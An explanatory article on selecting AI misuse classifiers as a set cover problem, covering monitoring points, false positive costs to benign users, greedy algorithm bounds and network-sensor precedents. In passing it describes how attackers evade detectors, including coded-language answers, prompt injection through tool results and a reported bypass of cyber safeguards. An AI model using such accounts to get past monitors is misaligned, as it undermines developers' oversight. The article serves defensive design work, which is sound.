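# Choosing which misuse classifiers to deploy: set cover, greedy selection and the cost to benign users

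## What is a misuse classifier, and what does it cost benign users?

A misuse classifier is an automated detector that reads the traffic of an AI service and flags suspected misuse. Developers of general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini worry most about help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They train the models themselves to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training methods too fragile to suffice. Determined users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. So developers add classifiers, usually smaller AI models that can stop a request or an answer.

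Classifiers also flag benign users. A security engineer's questions can look much like an attacker's, and in a large service even a tiny error rate affects many users. A developer must choose which of many possible classifiers to deploy, and each one catches some kinds of attack and bothers some benign users. The chosen set is called a placement here. Mathematicians call this kind of choice set cover. Each set has a weight, and the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain everything on a list.

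### Monitoring points

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent why a company's login page failed a security audit. The agent can open files, search the web and run code. The request is legitimate, and it passes through several monitoring points in the service, which are places where the AI developer can run a classifier.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model starts to answer. Blocking a prompt at this stage also saves the computation needed to answer it, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of such defences.

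The model then turns the prompt into activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its reply. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Running it adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, and OpenAI added activation classifiers to its own cyber safeguards with GPT-5.6.

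Another classifier can read the answer a few tokens at a time as it appears and cut it off partway. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic give this classifier the prompt as well as the answer, because attackers had got models to reply in coded language, which looks harmless to a detector that reads only the answer.

The programmer's agent also uses tools, and the tool traffic can carry attacks too. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers configure their own classifiers at four positions: the user's input, the tool call that the agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. The tool's response matters because a web page or file can contain instructions that a third party has planted for the agent (prompt injection), in which case the user may be the victim. Anthropic's checks on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, also cover memory, search results, files and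 connected apps. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, content that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. On Foundry, an agent's own settings replace those of the underlying model, so an agent with violence detection only on its input and output has no violence detection on its tool traffic.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests that each look ordinary. Classifiers that work on a whole conversation catch some of it, and checking the account's history catches more. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts each request into a risk band and acts when an organisation repeatedly reaches the high bands.

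The last monitoring point comes after the conversation has ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes retroactive analysis of misuse patterns, and OpenAI lists offline detection among its layers. At this stage the provider can close an account but cannot take back an answer. The review also requires stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5 have 30-day data retention with no zero-retention option. Retention somewhat reduces privacy for every customer, including those whom no classifier ever flags.

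### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a verdict. Write *s(x)* for the score of an exchange *x*, and *t* for a threshold that the developer picks. The classifier flags *x* when *s(x) > t*. Two quantities then describe how well it works:

- Recall, *R(t)*: the share of attacks with *s(x) > t*.
- False positive rate, *F(t)*: the share of benign exchanges with *s(x) > t*.

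Lowering *t* raises both, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this extra band a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and again chose a wide one for the follow-up model, Fable 5.1.

Only some points on the trade-off matter in practice. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues score their detectors only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because performance at low false positive rates determines whether a service can use a classifier at all. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of both kinds of error, and give the most weight to false alarms in ordinary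 traffic.

Recall needs to be stated for a specific attack class, which is a known kind of misuse attempt defined by what the attacker seeks, how the attacker disguises it, or both. A weapons question in a rare language and the same question spread over a long conversation belong to different classes, and a classifier may catch nearly all attacks in one class but few in the other. An average over both would hide the gap. Recall also differs from protection, since the model may still refuse an attack that gets past the classifier. Wang and colleagues separately measure how many attacks pass the classifier and how many end in a harmful answer.

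The false positive rate depends just as heavily on which benign traffic is used to measure it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares detectors that read tool results. A probe with standard training flagged a median of 80% of the harmless counterparts of attacked tool results, and 98% of harmless texts that resembled an attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut those figures to 17% and 11% in applications included in the training. These texts are hard cases by design, so the figures are not rates for everyday traffic, but they show how much a false positive rate can change when only the benign sample changes.

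A low rate of false flags per exchange can also add up to a much higher rate per user. If false flags fell at random, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would give a person with 1,000 exchanges a year about a 39% chance of at least one false flag that year. In practice, false flags cluster on people whose work resembles an attack, so most users face a lower chance than this and some are flagged many times.

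### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are rare. If 10 of one million exchanges are malicious, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate flags 9 of the malicious ones. It also flags about 500 of the 999,990 benign exchanges, so under 2% of its roughly 509 flags are correct.

The 0.05% is realistic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their system on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it flagged that share of queries, down from 0.38% for an earlier generation. Strictly this is a share of all queries, so it includes whatever real attacks the system caught, and the false positive rate can hardly be higher. The figure of 10 attacks in a million is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. With recall fixed at 90%:

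| Malicious exchanges per million | False positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38% | 3,800 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 900 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 495 | 9,000 | 95% |

Better recall barely improves precision in the second row. Even if the detector caught every attack at the same false positive rate, less than 2% of the items it flagged would be attacks. Precision improves substantially only with a lower false positive rate or a higher share of attacks, and that share can differ between monitoring points. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* assumes that 1% of tool results carry an attack, as in the last row, whereas Cunningham, Peng and colleagues treat harmful prompts as a negligible fraction of production traffic.

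### What happens to a flagged user

Five hundred false flags can be trivial or serious, depending on what the service does next. Some flags are never visible to the user. A Foundry customer can have a model's content annotated but not blocked, and in a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious traffic to a more accurate one.

A delay makes the user wait for seconds. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, then either release the answer or stop the request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean OpenAI has found that they broke the rules.

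Benign users who are refused lose the answer, or at least the time it takes to rephrase. They can also lose money, because Anthropic charges for some Fable 5 requests that it blocks before any output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. The charge applies to biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic chose these areas because its false positive rates are lowest there, but a benign user wrongly flagged in one of them still pays.

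With fallback, a less capable model answers instead. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic by default re-runs it on one of its Opus models, labels the answer with that model's name, and keeps the conversation on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses. Fallback may make no difference for an easy question, but it may be little better than a refusal for work near the limit of the stronger model's ability. The weaker models have their own classifiers, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of requests that fall back again or are blocked. Fallback rates also change a lot as developers retrain their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut biology fallback rates by about 85%.

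Human review means that a stranger reads a conversation the user may have thought was private. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical service whose staff examine the worst incidents and report users to the authorities. But review can also protect people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that human review and warnings will come before the company suspends an individual user of a customer's product.

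Suspension is the most harmful outcome for benign users, and one person's activity can get others suspended. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its end users. If it has not done so, suspicious cyber activity by one of them can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation for seven days, though the organisation can appeal to support to regain access sooner. Identifiers reduce this harm but do not eliminate it, because under OpenAI's general safety checks, the company blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation and currently has no way to unblock it.

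Services usually suspend people for repeated flags, and the arithmetic above explains why. Suppose 10 users in a million are malicious and the same error rates apply to each request. After one flag, the odds that a user is malicious are about 1 to 55. A second, independent flag would raise them to about 32 to 1. The independence assumption is weak, however, because a toxicologist whose first question triggers a classifier will probably trigger it again with the next, for the same reason.

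It is hard to tell how many suspensions are mistaken. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, with 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. For the second half, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded in each period. This is not an estimate of the false positive rate, because about 95% of the banned accounts never appealed and misuse classifiers were not the only cause of the bans.

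A developer comparing classifiers therefore has to multiply the number of false flags by the harm each one does. For example, 500 ten-second delays add up to less than an hour and a half of waiting, while 500 week-long suspensions add up to more than nine years of lost access.

### Two versions of the decision

A developer can choose to cover every known attack class at the least cost to benign users. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Before restoring it, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws,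 so the technique had not exposed an ability unique to the new model. Requiring coverage of every known attack class ignores that some classes may matter little.

The other version of the problem sets a limit on false positives and tries to catch as much misuse as possible within it. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they compared an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with a single classifier that reads both together. They set each system's thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to try to get past them. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. That is about half the rate, though the comparison is uncertain with only two vulnerabilities in the newer system.

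If a developer sets a budget that limits how many innocent people are flagged, some known attack classes may remain uncovered. To choose which ones, the developer needs a view of how much worse one kind of attack is than another. The covering rule doesn't require that ranking, because every known class must be covered, but it sets no limit on the number of innocent people flagged.

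## How does choosing classifiers become a set cover problem?

Both versions of the decision depend on which attack classes each classifier catches and how many benign users it flags. A developer with this information can write the choice as a set cover problem. The attack classes are the elements to cover. Each classifier corresponds to the set of classes it catches, and its weight is the number of benign users it flags.

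Take an invented service whose developer knows of six attack classes:

- *a*: a direct request for harmful help
- *b*: an encoded request
- *c*: a request split over several messages
- *d*: an answer in coded language
- *e*: a malicious instruction in a tool result
- *f*: misuse spread over several sessions

The developer has four candidate classifiers:

| Classifier | What it reads | Classes it catches | Benign users flagged per 10,000 |
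|---|---|---|---|
| P | History of the user's messages | a, b, c | 5 |
| Q | Outputs and tool log | d, e, f | 5 |
| R | A single exchange | a, b, d, e | 6 |
| S | Account history | c, f | 9 |

P and Q together catch all six classes and flag 5 + 5 = 10 benign users in 10,000. R and S also catch all six but flag 15. Every other combination that catches all six contains one of these pairs plus something unnecessary, so P and Q are the full cover that flags the fewest benign users.

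### Two integer programs

Four classifiers allow only 16 placements, which a developer can check by hand. For longer lists it helps to write the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let *p* be 1 if the developer deploys P and 0 otherwise, and define *q*, *r* and *s* in the same way. The task is to minimise 5*p* + 5*q* + 6*r* + 9*s* subject to four conditions:

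- *p* + *r* ≥ 1 (classes a and b)
- *p* + *s* ≥ 1 (class c)
- *q* + *r* ≥ 1 (classes d and e)
- *q* + *s* ≥ 1 (class f)

Each condition counts the deployed classifiers that catch a given class and requires at least one. Without P, the first two conditions require both R and S, at a cost of 15. Without Q, the last two conditions require the same pair. The only other option is to deploy both P and Q, which meets all four conditions at a cost of 10.

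In general, let *uⱼ* be the number of benign users that classifier *j* flags, and let *xⱼ* be 1 if the developer deploys that classifier and 0 if not. The developer chooses the *xⱼ* to minimise the sum of *uⱼxⱼ* over all classifiers, so that for every attack class, the *xⱼ* of the classifiers that catch it add up to at least 1.

If S leads to suspensions and P only to short delays, *uⱼ* can be the head count multiplied by the harm of each flag. To choose thresholds as well, the developer can enter a classifier once for each threshold under consideration, with the classes it catches and the *uⱼ* at that threshold. A lower threshold catches at least the same classes as a higher one, so the cover with the lowest total *uⱼ* never includes two versions of one classifier.

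The second program starts from a budget *B*, the largest number of benign users that the developer is willing to flag. Each attack class *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which expresses how much catching that class matters. Each class also has another unknown, *yᵢ*, which is 1 if a deployed classifier catches class *i* and 0 if not. The developer maximises the sum of *wᵢyᵢ* under two conditions. The total of *uⱼxⱼ* may not exceed *B*, and *yᵢ* may not exceed the number of deployed classifiers that catch class *i*, so a class counts towards the sum only if at least one deployed classifier catches it. Computer scientists call this budgeted maximum coverage, and *The Ground-Set-Cost Budgeted Maximum Coverage Problem* mentions scheduling jobs and siting facilities among its other uses.

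If all six classes have equal weight, the best placements in the example are:

| Budget (benign users flagged per 10,000) | Best placement | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | None | 0 |
| 5 | P or Q | 3 |
| 6 to 9 | R | 4 |
| 10 or more | P and Q | 6 |

R is the best choice at a budget of 6 but is not part of the best choice at a budget of 10, so a developer whose budget grows from 6 to 10 has to remove it. The greedy rule repeatedly adds the classifier with the lowest cost per newly covered class and never removes one, and here it ends with R and S at a cost of 15.

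The weights, like the budget, can change which choice is best. Suppose the developer thinks that misuse spread over sessions is three times as important as any other class. With a budget of 6, R still scores 4, but Q now scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so Q is the better choice.

### Diminishing returns

On its own, S catches two classes. It adds only one class to a placement that already contains P, since P catches class c, and it adds none to a placement that contains both P and Q. In general, adding other classifiers to a placement never increases the number of new classes a given classifier would contribute. Most of what theorists can prove about choosing classifiers depends on this property.

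Write *N(A)* for the number of attack classes that a placement *A* covers. Two definitions apply to *N* and to any other function that assigns a number to each placement:

- *N* is monotone if adding classifiers never lowers it: *N(A)* ≤ *N(B)* whenever *B* contains everything in *A*.
- *N* is submodular if a classifier adds at least as much to a smaller placement as to a larger one that contains it. In symbols, *N(A* ∪ {*x*}*)* − *N(A)* ≥ *N(B* ∪ {*x*}*)* − *N(B)* whenever *B* contains everything in *A* and the classifier *x* is not in *B*.

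Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, prove that coverage has both properties. If *B* contains everything in *A*, then *B* covers every class that *A* covers, so *N* is monotone. Adding *x* to *B* adds the classes that *x* catches and *B* misses. *A* misses those classes too, because *B* covers everything that *A* covers. So adding *x* to *A* adds them as well, and the gain for *A* is at least as large.

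The proof still works if the classes have non-negative weights, because it compares two groups of classes, one inside the other, and the larger group still weighs at least as much. Dutta and colleagues also give the general rule that adding submodular functions with non-negative weights produces another submodular function.

This lets us replace the count of covered classes with other measures of protection. Guillory and Bilmes (2010) describe the general problem, submodular set cover, in *Interactive Submodular Set Cover*. Given a cost for each item and a monotone submodular function *F*, the problem is to find the lowest-cost collection that gives *F* the same value as the full set of items. Ordinary set cover is the special case in which *F* counts the covered elements.

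If no available classifier catches some class, the integer program for full coverage has no solution, because the condition for that class requires zero to be at least one. Submodular set cover still has a solution, because it only requires the chosen classifiers to catch every class that the full set catches. However, a developer who looks only at that solution could overlook the uncovered class.

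A developer can also require less than full coverage. Guillory and Bilmes show that requiring *F* to reach some level *α* makes the problem no harder in principle, because capping *F* at *α* leaves it monotone and submodular. In the example, relaxing the requirement from six classes to five doesn't lower the cost, because P with Q covers all six at a cost of 10, while the lowest-cost placements that cover exactly five, P with R and Q with R, each have a cost of 11. Relaxing it to four classes lowers the cost to 6, because R alone is then enough.

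Another option is to require backup, so that each class is still covered if one classifier fails. The objective is then the number of deployed classifiers that catch each class, capped at two and summed over all classes. This total is also submodular, since a cap of this kind preserves diminishing returns, as Dutta and colleagues show. In the example, exactly two classifiers catch each class, so full backup requires all four, at a total cost of 25.

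### Precedents in network security

Network defenders had a similar problem long before AI developers did. An organisation can attach intrusion sensors, which look for malicious traffic, to many points in its network. Traditionally it puts them at the perimeter, where they miss what an intruder does after getting inside. Noel and Jajodia, in *Advanced Vulnerability Analysis and Intrusion Detection through Predictive Attack Graphs*, treat sensor placement as a set cover problem.

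Their software first scans the network for vulnerable programs and for the connections that firewalls allow. It then simulates sequences of known exploits, in which each exploit can make the next one possible. The result is an attack graph, a map of every known route from an assumed starting point to the machines that matter most. The steps in this graph are the elements to cover. Each router corresponds to the set of steps whose traffic passes through it, and the aim is to cover every step with as few sensors as possible.

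The fullest account, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Cyber Attack Modeling, Analysis, and Visualization* (2010), applies the method to a partly real, partly simulated test network with eight subnets of 10 to 20 machines each. After the software groups the machines by subnet, five attack steps remain, and four routers are candidates for a sensor. A version of the greedy rule picks two routers, which together cover all five steps. This is the smallest possible set, but the test was easy. One attack step passes through only one of the four routers, and another step only through a second, so every full cover has to include those two, and they also cover the other three steps.

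Noel and Jajodia don't consider false alarms when choosing where to place sensors. They do worry about them, and warn that sensors everywhere could flood analysts with alerts, but they handle the problem after placement by ranking the alerts. An alert close to a critical machine gets high priority, and an alert between two machines with no known route between them is probably false. An analyst who sees an alert three steps away from anything important can wait for a second one before acting.

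Chen, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Optimising IDS Sensor Placement*, object that this approach ignores how much traffic each location carries. It favours routers on many attack routes, even busy ones, where a sensor raises more false alarms. They searched instead for placements that do well on four measures at once: the number of sensors, the share of attacks detected, the share of alerts that are false, and the cost of monitoring. They tested this on a simulated network of 180 nodes with 154 probing attacks, in which every sensor had a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate.

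More sensors generally caught more attacks and produced a higher share of false alerts, but the locations mattered too. One placement of seven sensors caught about 94% of attacks, the same share as a placement of six, and a slightly smaller share of its alerts were false (42.75% against 44.49%). The experiment also showed diminishing returns. Detecting half of the attacks took a monitoring budget of 7 units, detecting over two-thirds took 12, and detecting 90% took 25.

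Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon (2011), in *Approximation Algorithms for Determining Placement of Intrusion Detectors*, include false alarms in a detector's cost. For each attack goal, a detector's expected cost is the cost of responding to its alerts, whether true or false, plus the damage from the attacks it misses. They then look for the most beneficial set of detectors under a cap on total cost, using models of an online shop and an internet telephone system. This is close to the budgeted program above, except that they calculate the benefit of each detector as if it were the only one. That method would count P and R as covering seven classes, three plus four, although together they cover only five.

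*A Quantitative Methodology for Security Monitor Deployment*, by Thakore, Weaver and Sanders, presents the closest match to the pair of programs above. One program finds the most useful set of monitors under a cost limit, and the other finds the cheapest set that meets stated detection requirements. Usefulness can include coverage, redundancy, and confidence that an intruder has not tampered with the monitors. Cost is the money spent on processor time, memory, storage, network use and upkeep.

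They tried the method on a small web service with four sources of logs (remote logins, the firewall, the web server and the database) and five kinds of attack. With a limit of one dollar per unit of time, which was too little for all four, the program left out the firewall log. That log helped to detect only one of the five attacks, a password-guessing attack that the login log also revealed. The method has no term for false alarms, and they assume that whoever analyses the logs will always recognise an attack if the necessary evidence is there.

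Security researchers still use this framing. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) applies it to public sources of threat intelligence, which can warn of attacks on critical infrastructure. The aim is again to cover the most incidents with a given number of sources. The best three of eight sources covered 52 of 54 incidents (96.3%), while random sets of three, drawn from seven of the eight, covered 56.5% on average.

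The problem of choosing misuse classifiers differs from the network work mainly in what cost means. In most of the network work, cost is hardware, money or an analyst's time, and false alarms are a side issue or one objective among several. In the model used here, the cost is the benign users who are wrongly flagged.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) makes the same trade-off without set cover. Its only safeguard is a general-purpose language model with instructions to allow or block each message. The goal is to find instructions that let through as many benign messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks under a fixed limit. This resembles the full-coverage program, except that there is only one detector and it may miss a few attacks.

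*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selects several defences for different stages of an AI system. It first discards defences, and combinations within a stage, that make the system much less useful. It tests the rest against representative attacks, keeps the best at each stage, then tests combinations across stages. Since it measures combinations directly, it doesn't have to assume that the defences' effects add up. But 20 defences have over a million possible combinations, so the method has to discard most candidates early. This could eliminate a defence that is mediocre alone but valuable in combination with one at another stage.

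A covering program needs less data, but the data must show which attacks each detector catches. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compares detectors for AI agents that people run on their own computers. The detectors caught between 23 and 55 of 55 attacks and raised false alarms on between 3 and 58 of 60 benign runs. The false alarm totals can serve as the detectors' costs, but the attack totals don't show how much the detectors overlap. Two detectors that each catch 30 of the 55 attacks might catch the same 30, or they might catch all 55 between them.

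### What the model assumes

The model makes four assumptions, and the network precedents share some of them.

Set cover treats each class as either covered or not, but a real classifier has some recall between 0% and 100% for each class. The developer therefore has to pick a cut-off, for example 90%, and count a class as covered if recall reaches it. A classifier with 89% recall then doesn't count as covering the class, while one with 90% counts the same as a perfect classifier even though it misses one attack in ten. Noel and Jajodia simplify further by counting an attack step as covered if a sensor can monitor its traffic, whether or not the sensor would recognise the attack.

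The list of attack classes is complete and fixed. Noel and Jajodia can generate theirs automatically from network scans and a database of known exploits. Thakore and colleagues rely on an expert to write the list, which is closer to an AI developer's position. The best choice of classifiers can depend on how finely the expert divides the classes. Suppose the developer splits class f into three narrower classes, and Q and S each catch all three. With equal weights and a budget of 6, Q now covers five classes and R covers four, so the best choice switches from R to Q even though the attacks and classifiers are the same. The lowest-cost full cover is still P with Q.

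Whether classifier P catches class b depends only on P, not on what else the developer deploys. The model of Thakore and colleagues is more general, because an attack may become detectable only when evidence from several monitors is combined. If an attack shows up only in the web log and the database log together, the web log adds nothing on its own but adds one attack once the database log is present. Its contribution grows instead of diminishing, so the proof above fails. In their test, however, each of the five attacks was detectable from a single log, so for coverage it was an ordinary set cover problem.

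The total cost is the sum of the individual costs. This is natural for the monitors that Thakore and colleagues study, because each one uses its own processor time and storage. But the same benign user can set off both P and Q, and the total of 10 then counts that person twice.

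## How close to the best choice does the greedy rule come?

In the four-classifier example, the greedy rule's placement flags 15 benign users in 10,000, while the best full cover flags 10. In a service with a million benign users, that is 500 more people than necessary. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how large this excess can get, and developers can also use the proof to check a particular result.

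### The rule, step by step

The greedy rule starts with an empty placement and repeats three steps until every attack class is covered:

1. For each remaining classifier, count the attack classes it would newly cover.
2. Divide the classifier's cost by that count to get its price per class.
3. Add the classifier with the lowest price.

In the example, P catches a, b and c, Q catches d, e and f, R catches a, b, d and e, and S catches c and f. Their prices are:

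| Classifier | Cost | Price at the start | Price after adding R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 5/1 = 5 |
| Q | 5 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 5/1 = 5 |
| R | 6 | 6/4 = 1.5 | already chosen |
| S | 9 | 9/2 = 4.5 | 9/2 = 4.5 |

The rule takes R and then S, for a total cost of 15. Taking R first is the mistake. R has a slightly lower cost per class than P or Q, but it leaves c and f uncovered, and the only ways to cover both are S for 9 or P and Q together for 10.

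Pruning redundant classifiers at the end doesn't help here, because only R catches a, b, d and e in this placement, and only S catches c and f. Pruning is still worth doing when the list contains several thresholds for the same classifier, because the greedy rule may choose a strict version early and a more lenient one later, and the lenient version makes the strict one unnecessary.

### A limit on the excess cost

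If the classifiers' costs add, the greedy rule's total cost is at most *H(d)* times the lowest possible cost, where *d* is the largest number of attack classes that any one classifier catches and *H(d)* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*d*. *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* (Young, 2008) proves this by dividing the cost of the greedy selection among the attack classes.

Each time the rule adds a classifier, we charge its current price to every class it newly covers. In the example, we charge 1.5 to each of a, b, d and e, and 4.5 to each of c and f. We charge each class exactly once, so the charges add up to the total cost of 15.

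Take any classifier in the best cover, and suppose it costs *u* and catches *k* classes. List those classes in the order the greedy rule covers them. Just before the rule covers the first one, all *k* are uncovered, so the rule could add this classifier at a price of *u*/*k*. The rule always takes the lowest price, so the charge to the first class is at most *u*/*k*. Just before the rule covers the second class, at least *k* − 1 are still uncovered, so the charge is at most *u*/(*k* − 1). The limit keeps rising until it reaches *u* for the last class. Together, the *k* classes are charged at most *u*(1/*k* + ... + 1/2 + 1), which is *u* times *H(k)*.

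Every attack class belongs to at least one classifier in the best cover, so adding up these limits over the best cover accounts for every charge. The sum is at most *H(d)* times the cost of the best cover.

In the example, P costs 5 and catches three classes. The limits on the charges for a, b and c are 1.67, 2.5 and 5, and the actual charges are 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. The numbers for Q are the same. The broadest classifier, R, catches four classes, and *H(4)* is about 2.08, so by the theorem the greedy total can be at most about 20.8. The actual total is 15, which is 1.5 times the best possible total of 10.

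Johnson, Lovász and Stein proved the bound for equal costs in the mid-1970s, and Chvátal extended it to unequal costs in 1979. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof.

*H(d)* grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of *d* plus 0.58. If the broadest classifier catches 10 attack classes, the greedy placement costs at most 2.93 times the minimum. If it catches 100, the factor is 5.19.

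Young also gives a bound that can be tighter when one classifier is very broad but a full cover still needs many classifiers. If costs are measured in units of the most expensive classifier, the greedy cost is at most *C*(1 + ln(*n*/*C*)) + 1, where *C* is the cost of the best cover and *n* is the number of attack classes. Suppose there are 200 attack classes, all classifiers cost the same, the best cover has 20 of them, and the broadest catches 100 classes. The harmonic bound limits the greedy rule to 103 classifiers, and this one limits it to 67.

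### How the worst case arises

*New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) describes a family of problems in which the greedy rule comes arbitrarily close to the harmonic bound. In a version with six attack classes, six narrow classifiers each catch a different class and flag 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60 benign users. One broad classifier catches all six and flags 61.

At the start, the broad classifier flags 61/6 ≈ 10.2 benign users per class, so the greedy rule picks the narrow one that flags 10. The broad classifier would then newly cover only five classes, at 12.2 users each, so the rule picks the next narrow one, which flags 12. The same thing happens at every step, down to the last class, where the broad classifier would flag 61 users and the narrow one flags 60. The rule ends up with all six narrow classifiers, which flag 147 users in total, 2.41 times the best result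 of 61. The bound, *H(6)*, is 2.45.

Real costs are unlikely to fit this pattern so exactly. But developers have to choose between several specialised classifiers and one general one, and the greedy rule can choose badly whenever the specialised ones look slightly better at each step. An easy precaution is to compare the total cost of the greedy selection with the cost of any single classifier that covers everything.

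### Checking one particular result

We can also use the charges from the proof to judge how good one greedy placement is. For each classifier, chosen or not, we add up the charges to all the classes it catches and divide the sum by the classifier's cost. The charges for P add up to 7.5, which is 1.5 times its cost. The ratio is also 1.5 for Q and is 1 for R and S, so the largest ratio is 1.5.

Dividing every charge by 1.5 ensures that the charges on each classifier's classes add up to no more than the classifier's cost. A full cover catches every class, so it must cost at least the sum of the reduced charges, which is 15/1.5 = 10. P and Q together cost exactly 10, so the developer has proved they are a best cover without listing all the alternatives.

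In general, the greedy placement costs at most this largest ratio times the minimum. The ratio never exceeds *H(d)*, by the harmonic theorem, but it may be much lower on a particular list. Young points out that the theorem's proof implicitly constructs a bound of this kind using linear programming, which is optimisation with linear costs and conditions that doesn't require whole numbers.

### Other measures of coverage

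In 1982 Laurence Wolsey extended the guarantee from set cover to submodular set cover. The slightly modified greedy rule repeatedly adds the classifier with the lowest cost per unit of increase in the coverage measure *F*, until *F* is as high as it would be with every classifier deployed.

Guillory and Bilmes report that if *F* takes only whole-number values, the cost is at most *H(m)* times the minimum, where *m* is the largest value of *F* for a single classifier. When *F* counts attack classes, *m* equals *d*, which gives the harmonic bound again.

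algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* lists two special cases that matter here. One is requiring a backup for every class. A single classifier still adds at most 1 for each class it catches, so the bound doesn't get worse. The other is covering only a given number of classes. In the example, a developer who needs any five of the six classes gets R from the first greedy step. Only one more class then counts, so S now costs 9 per useful class, and P and Q cost 5. The rule adds P or Q for a total of 11, much closer to the best cost of 10 than its total for all six classes.

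The guarantee is weaker when the values aren't whole numbers, as when a classifier gets partial credit for catching some of the attacks in a class. With whole numbers, a classifier's remaining contribution falls by at least 1 each time it falls, so the sum in the proof has at most *m* terms. Fractional contributions can shrink in many tiny steps. *The Online Submodular Cover Problem* (Gupta and Levin, 2025) gives Wolsey's bound for such cases as 1 + ln(*f*max/*f*min), where *f*max is the largest gain any classifier can make and *f*min is the smallest gain above zero.

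The guarantee weakens as the values are measured on a finer scale. If the largest gain is 4 and the smallest is 0.01, the greedy cost could be up to 6.99 times the minimum. If every value is a multiple of 0.01, the developer can multiply them all by 100 and use the whole-number bound, but this only lowers the factor to *H(400)*, which is about 6.57.

A developer who needs full coverage can avoid this problem if the fractions are only class weights. Weights don't affect whether a placement covers everything, so the rule can count each class as 1 and keep the bound of *H(d)*.

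Weights can still change which cover the greedy rule finds. Suppose c and f count double. P and Q then each cost 5/4 = 1.25 per unit at the start, R still costs 1.5, and S costs 2.25. The rule takes P and then Q, which together form the best cover. Splitting each of c and f into two narrower classes would have the same effect, provided the same classifiers catch both halves. The developer can run the rule several times with different weights and keep the lowest-cost full cover. The harmonic bound still applies as long as one run counts every class equally.

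### A budget with equal costs

Suppose the developer has a fixed budget and wants to cover as much as possible. If every classifier flags the same number of benign users, the budget is a number *k* of classifiers. The greedy rule adds whichever classifier covers the most new classes, or the most new weight, until it has *k*. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that these classifiers cover at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best *k* classifiers would cover.

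Dutta and colleagues give a short form of the proof, which tracks the gap in coverage between the greedy set and the best set. Let *V* be the coverage of the best *k* classifiers, and *v* the coverage the greedy rule has reached so far. Adding all *k* of these classifiers to the current set would raise its coverage by at least *V* − *v*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain. So at least one of them would add (*V* − *v*)/*k* or more on its own, and the greedy rule picks a classifier that adds at least that much.

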